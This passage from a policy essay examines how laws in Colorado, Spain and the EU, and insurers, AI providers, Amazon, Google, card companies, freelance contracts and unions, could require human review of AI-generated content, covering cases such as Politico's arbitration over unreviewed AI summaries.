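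Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* explains that Colorado's rewritten AI law keeps duties on notice, disclosure, record-keeping, and "human review and reconsideration". Reconsideration comes after a decision, so it can correct a mistake but not stop the mistake from taking effect. The law could apply to a letting agent who used AI to choose tenants, but it would not apply to one who used AI to describe flats, even if the descriptions were wrong.

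### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's new customer service law applies directly to chatbots. It came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt. In October, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) still gave the deadline as 28 December 2026.

Under Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), a company can't use an automated system as its only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in a chatbot conversation. That person must answer in real time, and the company must deal with 95% of these requests within an average of three minutes.

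The law covers a company or group that sells mainly to consumers if it met any one of three tests in the previous financial year: at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover, or a balance sheet above €43 million. It also covers certain essential services at any size, including energy, water, post and passenger transport by bus or coach. A family-run coach company might therefore have to comply even though a walking-tour company of the same size would not.

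Smaller firms still have a more general duty. The same reform restated a rule in Spain's main consumer law that businesses offering customer service by phone or online must guarantee "direct personal attention". Confianza Online's *Guía sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela* notes that the amended law applies to firms of any size. The law doesn't set a three-minute limit, so a small shop could presumably let its chatbot answer at night and have the owner reply in the morning. The shop also has to respond to complaints within 15 days.

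A right to reach a person helps customers who suspect that something is wrong. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, and so had no reason to ask for a person. The right might have helped the British shop owner more than the customer, since a person who joined the conversation could have stopped it long before the discount reached 80%.

### What each law covers

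| Law and status in December 2026 | Size threshold | Does it require review? | Work it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk systems: mostly from 2 December 2027 | None, but simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for smaller firms | Yes, oversight by competent people | Almost none of the four kinds |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: applies now | None, but lower maximum fines for smaller firms | No, but review can replace a label on text | Articles, realistic event pictures, chatbots |
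| Product Liability Directive: products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | None | No | Possibly chatbots, if someone suffers injury or damage |
| California's AB 316: in force | None | No | All four, if someone sues |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: from 1 January 2027 | The old exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees mainly concerned duties that no longer exist | Only reconsideration after certain decisions | Almost none of the four kinds |
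| Spain's customer service law: companies must comply by 28 December 2026 | 250 workers, €50 million turnover or €43 million balance sheet; none for essential services | No, but customers can ask for a person | Chatbots |
| Spain's general consumer law: in force | None | No, but firms must offer personal attention | Chatbots |

In the table, court filings appear only under AB 316, which could matter if a client sued a lawyer over invented cases. Courts already have their own rules on checking citations, which are stricter than any law in the table.

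### Should small firms be exempt?

The first argument for exempting small deployers is that fixed costs take a larger share of their revenue. Spain's law ties customer service hours to the hours when people can buy, so an online shop that takes orders all night must offer service all night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at €15 an hour costs about €131,000 a year. That is 0.3% of turnover for a retailer that takes €50 million a year, though a firm that size would need more than one person. For a shop that takes €300,000, it is 44%, and the shop would have to shut down its chatbot or go out of business.

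Paperwork has a similar effect. A risk assessment takes roughly as long to write for a chatbot that serves 30 customers a night as for one that serves 30,000, and a sole trader has no compliance department to write it. An owner who spends time on documents has less time to read transcripts, which would probably protect customers better.

However, a customer who gets a false answer about refunds loses the same amount whether the shop has three employees or 3,000. They may be worse off with the small shop, which is less likely to have the money to compensate them. Exempting small firms also exempts most firms. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small (Council of the EU, 2026).

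Thresholds can also mean that hiring one more person brings many new duties. Committees of the European Parliament used this argument to support extending relief to larger firms in a separate set of laws. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* describes a proposed category of firms with up to 1,000 employees. That might help a growing manufacturer, but it has little to do with a tour company with one part-time assistant. A Council of the EU text on the same package also states that any relief should preserve fair competition and a high level of consumer protection.

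Headcount is an especially poor measure of harm when AI does the work. The podcast company Inception Point AI had eight staff, and at 5 cents per listener its 12 million downloads would have brought in about $600,000. Its headcount and estimated revenue are both far below Spain's thresholds. A company that replaces employees with AI can move towards an exemption while reaching more people than before.

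Lawmakers can relieve small firms of some costs without taking protection away from customers. The Product Liability Directive lets a small software maker and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't claim money back from the software maker if the software is defective. The injured person can still sue either of them. Similarly, Spain requires even the smallest shops that use chatbots to let customers reach a person, but only large companies and essential services have to provide one within minutes.

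For published material, a threshold could depend on audience size or the danger of the subject instead of the number of employees. A blog with 50 readers could then go without a formal checking procedure, unless it gave advice that could be dangerous if wrong, such as where it is safe to swim.

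## Can insurers, platforms, AI vendors and contracts require review?

A tour company that no AI law covers may still depend on an insurer, an AI provider, a search engine and a card company. Any of these businesses could require the tour company to have a person check its AI output. The requirement would work only if the business could detect missing checks before an error does harm, and then penalize the tour company enough to matter. There is little evidence that most of these businesses use this power.

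### How an insurer could reward checking

In an invented example, the tour company's blog tells people where to swim and hike. If nobody checks the posts, the company has a 1 in 250 chance each year of facing a $500,000 injury claim, so its insurer pays an average of $2,000 a year. Having a guide confirm every safety claim cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the average cost to $500. The insurer could then take up to $1,500 off the annual premium. If it gave the full discount and the checks cost $1,000 a year, the company would save $500 a year.

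A discount works even if the company has only $3,000 in assets, because $1,500 off a bill is worth at least as much to a poor firm as to a rich one. But the company has to want insurance, and Shavell showed why firms with few assets may not want it.

The insurer also has to know whether the guide actually checks. It can't afford to regularly inspect a customer that pays $2,000 a year, but it could require the guide to keep a record of its checks as a condition of cover, and ask to see it only after a claim. Website software often records who approved each page and when, so keeping the record costs almost nothing.

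If the company can't produce the record, though, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving an injured swimmer with a claim against a firm that has only $3,000. In British motor insurance, by contrast, the insurer generally has to pay the injured person even if the driver broke the policy's conditions, and can then try to recover the money from the driver.

*ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an article in an insurance newsletter, predicts that the most successful insurers will tie AI cover to controls that reduce losses. It also warns that claims are hard to investigate if nobody has kept the prompts and logs. Lerner (2026), in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, reports that the first notices of policies that expressly cover AI had appeared by April 2026. It isn't clear whether any of these policies offers a small firm a lower premium for checking its output.

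### Verisk's generative AI exclusions

In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the ordinary policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some kinds of copying in advertisements. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that the broadest exclusion removes all of this cover for harm arising out of generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

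Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code. Neither the definition nor Verisk's summaries of the exclusions make an exception for output that a person has checked. A company that checks all its AI output could therefore lose the same cover as one that checks none.

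An exclusion can still encourage checking in a firm with plenty of assets, but it gives little incentive to a firm with too few assets to pay a judgment. Suppose an AI-written post by a firm with $3,000 causes a $100,000 injury. Ordinary insurance could cover the full amount, but under the exclusion the victim could get at most $3,000, which shifts at least $97,000 of the loss from the insurer to the victim.

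General liability insurance wouldn't have paid for most of the losses in the documented cases, because wasted journeys and fake citations cause neither injury nor damage. Lawyers and publishers need professional cover, usually called errors and omissions insurance. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. According to Insurance Journal, it applies both to content a firm makes with AI and to a firm's failure to notice that someone else used AI. A newspaper whose policy has this exclusion might have no cover for a supplement like Heat Index, even if none of its own staff had used a chatbot.

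In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers were using the Verisk exclusions, and Joe Lam, who helped write them, didn't know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly but thought some would cover AI for a higher premium instead. Policies without an exclusion may cover AI errors because they don't mention them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may pay for some AI losses.

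A small firm may not find out what its insurance covers until it makes a claim. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical five-person marketing agency whose AI-drafted advertisement leads to a lawsuit over a competitor's slogan. The owner expects the insurer to pay for a lawyer, but the insurer points to an exclusion added at the last renewal.

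### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include submissions that materially affect a person's rights, and the sensitive areas include law. An AI agent that wrote and filed a court brief by itself would clearly break the rule. A lawyer who had ChatGPT write a brief, skimmed it for grammar and filed it might not, because a person looked at the brief and submitted it. OpenAI doesn't define how thorough the review has to be.

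Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more demanding on this point. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. In 11 high-risk areas, including law, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" AI advice before an individual receives it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience and the authority to change the advice. The rule also applies to legal documents prepared for an individual to sign or file. It exempts internal drafting and research, as long as these aren't the final advice.

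Neither company lists journalism or tourism as a high-risk area. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed the automatic publication of AI-generated media content as high-risk, but it required professional review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions, and encouraged it for other content. That policy would probably have allowed an unchecked report of a football match.

Customer service isn't on either list. Anthropic requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, but this rule doesn't require businesses to check what the chatbot promises.

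Providers also can't usually see whether anyone reviews their output. A request for a post about five beaches looks the same whether a guide will read the draft or the assistant will publish it at once. A provider might notice missing review if its own AI agent writes the post and publishes it without pausing for a person's approval.

OpenAI used to review customers' applications before they launched. According to its list of past policy changes, in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and in November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. OpenAI said it would instead monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

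Both companies can cut off customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 but doesn't break them down by reason, so readers can't tell whether any were banned for skipping human review. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a study of 30 developers' rules, found that developers rarely reveal how they enforce them and that enforcement is difficult in practice.

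A ban may not hurt a small operator much either, since a tour company that loses its ChatGPT account can subscribe to another provider's chatbot the same afternoon. Providers have more influence over how their tools work. An AI agent that can post to a website could save everything as a draft by default, so that the owner would at least have to choose to publish without a check.

### Amazon's limits and Google's spam policy

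Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, lets authors sell books without a publisher or its editors. Its *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell Amazon if AI created any of the text, images or translations, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to mention AI that only suggested ideas or corrected their own writing. The EU's labelling rule lets some publishers review AI text instead of labelling it, but KDP requires the declaration even for carefully checked books, so the requirement gives authors no extra reason to check.

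Authors must also verify that AI content follows Amazon's other guidelines. These prohibit misleading descriptions and content that typically disappoints customers, but they don't require anyone to look up the places a guidebook describes.

Amazon's AI rule has stayed the same since September 2023, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing software. Authors can also ignore the rule. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose their AI use. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, describes a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. The rule doesn't ban such books, so some of their authors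 may well have declared their AI use.

A limit on uploads is easier to enforce, because Amazon can count books without knowing how anyone wrote them. Publishers Weekly reported that in 2023 Amazon reduced the limit to three new titles a day and let publishers ask for exceptions. The limit is now two titles per format per week, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). An author can publish about 104 ebooks a year under the new limit, compared with more than 1,000 under the 2023 limit. If Hart began in January 2025, her 370 novels come to nearly four a week. The new limit would roughly halve that if she published them all as ebooks through one account.

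The limit also reduces the sales an author loses by checking a book. Without a limit, an author who spends four hours reading a finished novel could have generated and sold another in that time. An author who has already used both of the week's uploads loses less by reading. But the limit doesn't require anyone to read the books, and it doesn't stop someone from publishing a single dangerous guide to edible mushrooms.

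Google has more power over a tour company's blog, which exists largely to attract visitors from Google searches. Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software wrote them. Google can move an offending site down its results or remove it, which a company that gets half its bookings through search might fear more than a fine.

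But the policy concerns the number and purpose of the pages, not whether anyone has checked them. Google also sees a page only after it is published, and an article about an imaginary hot spring may look as useful as one about a real spring. A business that publishes one false article among 50 good ones has little reason to fear the policy.

### Refunds through banks and ticket sellers

Customers who wouldn't sue over a £35 ticket may still ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. They can do this if, for example, the event never took place or was very different from its description. The seller can dispute the claim, but if it loses, it has to return the money and often pay a fee.

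British credit-card customers also have a legal right to claim from the card company when a seller misleads them or breaks a contract, but generally only for items that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer of a £35 ticket would have to rely on a chargeback, which comes from the card companies' own rules.

If 200 of the 850 ticket buyers in the earlier example get their £35 back this way, and the organiser pays a £20 fee each time, the organiser loses £11,000. If one buyer in ten sues instead, the organiser loses about £3,000 plus court fees.

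Chargebacks can work even if the organiser has already spent the ticket money. The company that processes the organiser's card payments then generally has to cover the refunds, so it has good reason to hold back part of the takings until the event is over. Some ticket sellers also pay organisers only after the event. An organiser who receives nothing until families have seen the warehouse has a strong reason to compare it with the advertising pictures beforehand. But an honest organiser with no savings may need the ticket money to hire the hall.

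Card companies and ticket sellers can't help people who bought nothing, such as those who drove to Weldborough after reading a free article, because there is no payment to reverse.

### Warranties from freelancers

A warranty is a promise in a contract that something is true. A syndicator could have a freelancer warrant that every book and person in an article exists and that every quotation is genuine. If the promise is false, the syndicator can claim its losses from the freelancer. An indemnity would also make the freelancer cover what the syndicator has to pay other people. But a writer who earns $15 for 500 words probably can't pay for the losses of two large newspapers.

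Some publishing contracts cover AI use but not fact-checking. Austrian publishers have adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien because of undisclosed AI use. Cancellation is a real penalty, but a publisher can impose it only after discovering the AI use.

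A contract that bans AI doesn't necessarily help a publisher detect its use. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that both the author's contract and the art contract for a fantasy novel prohibited AI. The publisher, Tor, still received a cover made with AI, and withdrew it after two artists raised doubts on Instagram. Andrews, the novel's author, now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art. An illustrator who painted the picture should have these files, which will be harder to produce for someone who generated it.

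A client could ask for similar evidence of facts by requiring a link or phone number for every book, place and quotation. An editor can then test a few entries before publication, and the contract can let the client withhold the fee if they are false, a penalty that can be imposed even on a freelancer with no savings. But at two minutes per title, looking up 15 books would take the whole half-hour that a $15 article pays for.

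### The Politico arbitration

A union contract stopped unreviewed AI output at Politico, a large American political news organisation. The union for journalists at Politico and its sister publication, E&E News, ratified the contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and include human oversight.

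The union brought a case over two tools. Live Summaries posted AI text about the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's homepage without human editing. Report-Builder gave paying subscribers 500-word reports that cited the journalists' work, without editorial review.

In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by failing to provide notice, bargaining or human oversight. He also found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports. In May 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

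These accounts come from the union that won. Press Gazette reported that Politico's leaders said they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly". The remedy removed the tools instead of adding an editor to check their output.

The journalists could see the tools' output, knew the subjects well enough to spot errors, and had a contract that let them take the company to arbitration. Even so, the remedy came 21 months after their first complaints in August 2024. A local newspaper with two reporters may have no union contract, and a freelancer who complains about a client's AI tool may stop getting work.

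### Who could notice missing review, and what could they do?

| | Could they notice before harm? | Cost to the operator | Evidence of an effect on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Yes, by asking for records | Higher premium or refused claim | Unclear, and Verisk's summaries don't distinguish checked from unchecked output |
| AI providers | Rarely, unless their own agent publishes the work | Lost account, often easy to replace | Many bans, but no figures on missing review |
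| Amazon | No, but it can count books | Removed books or a closed account | Fewer uploads, not necessarily more checking |
| Google | No | Lost search traffic | Unclear |
| Card companies and ticket sellers | No, but they can hold back money | Refunds, fees and late payment | Unclear |
| Clients | Yes, by asking for sources | Withheld fee or cancelled contract | Cancellations over AI use, not missing checks |
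| Unions | Yes, if members see the tool's output | Arbitration | Politico gave up two unreviewed tools |

### Unfair bans and small firms shut out

*Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors who suddenly lose their KDP account and every book in it. Amazon may withhold their royalties, and its emails give no reason or one too vague to understand. An author who doesn't know why the account was terminated can't tell whether more careful checking would have prevented it.

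Amazon says it tells authors when it removes a title and lets them appeal. Anthropic also accepts appeals against its bans. In both cases, the company that imposed the penalty decides the appeal. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned only about 1,700 bans. That could mean that most of the bans were correct, or that it is hard to persuade the company that it made a mistake.

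Private rules can also keep small firms out of a market. If a festival requires every tour company on its site to have insurance that covers AI errors, a large operator can ask a broker to negotiate that coverage, but a family firm may have to accept whatever standard policy it can get. If that policy excludes AI, the firm loses the work even if a guide checks every word it publishes.

Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. A tour company whose policy excludes AI is still covered when a guide's van hits a parked car. That is a fair argument for allowing exclusions, but an insurer could also offer to restore AI cover to firms that keep records of their checks. For a small policy, the insurer may decide that reading those records would cost more than the extra premium.
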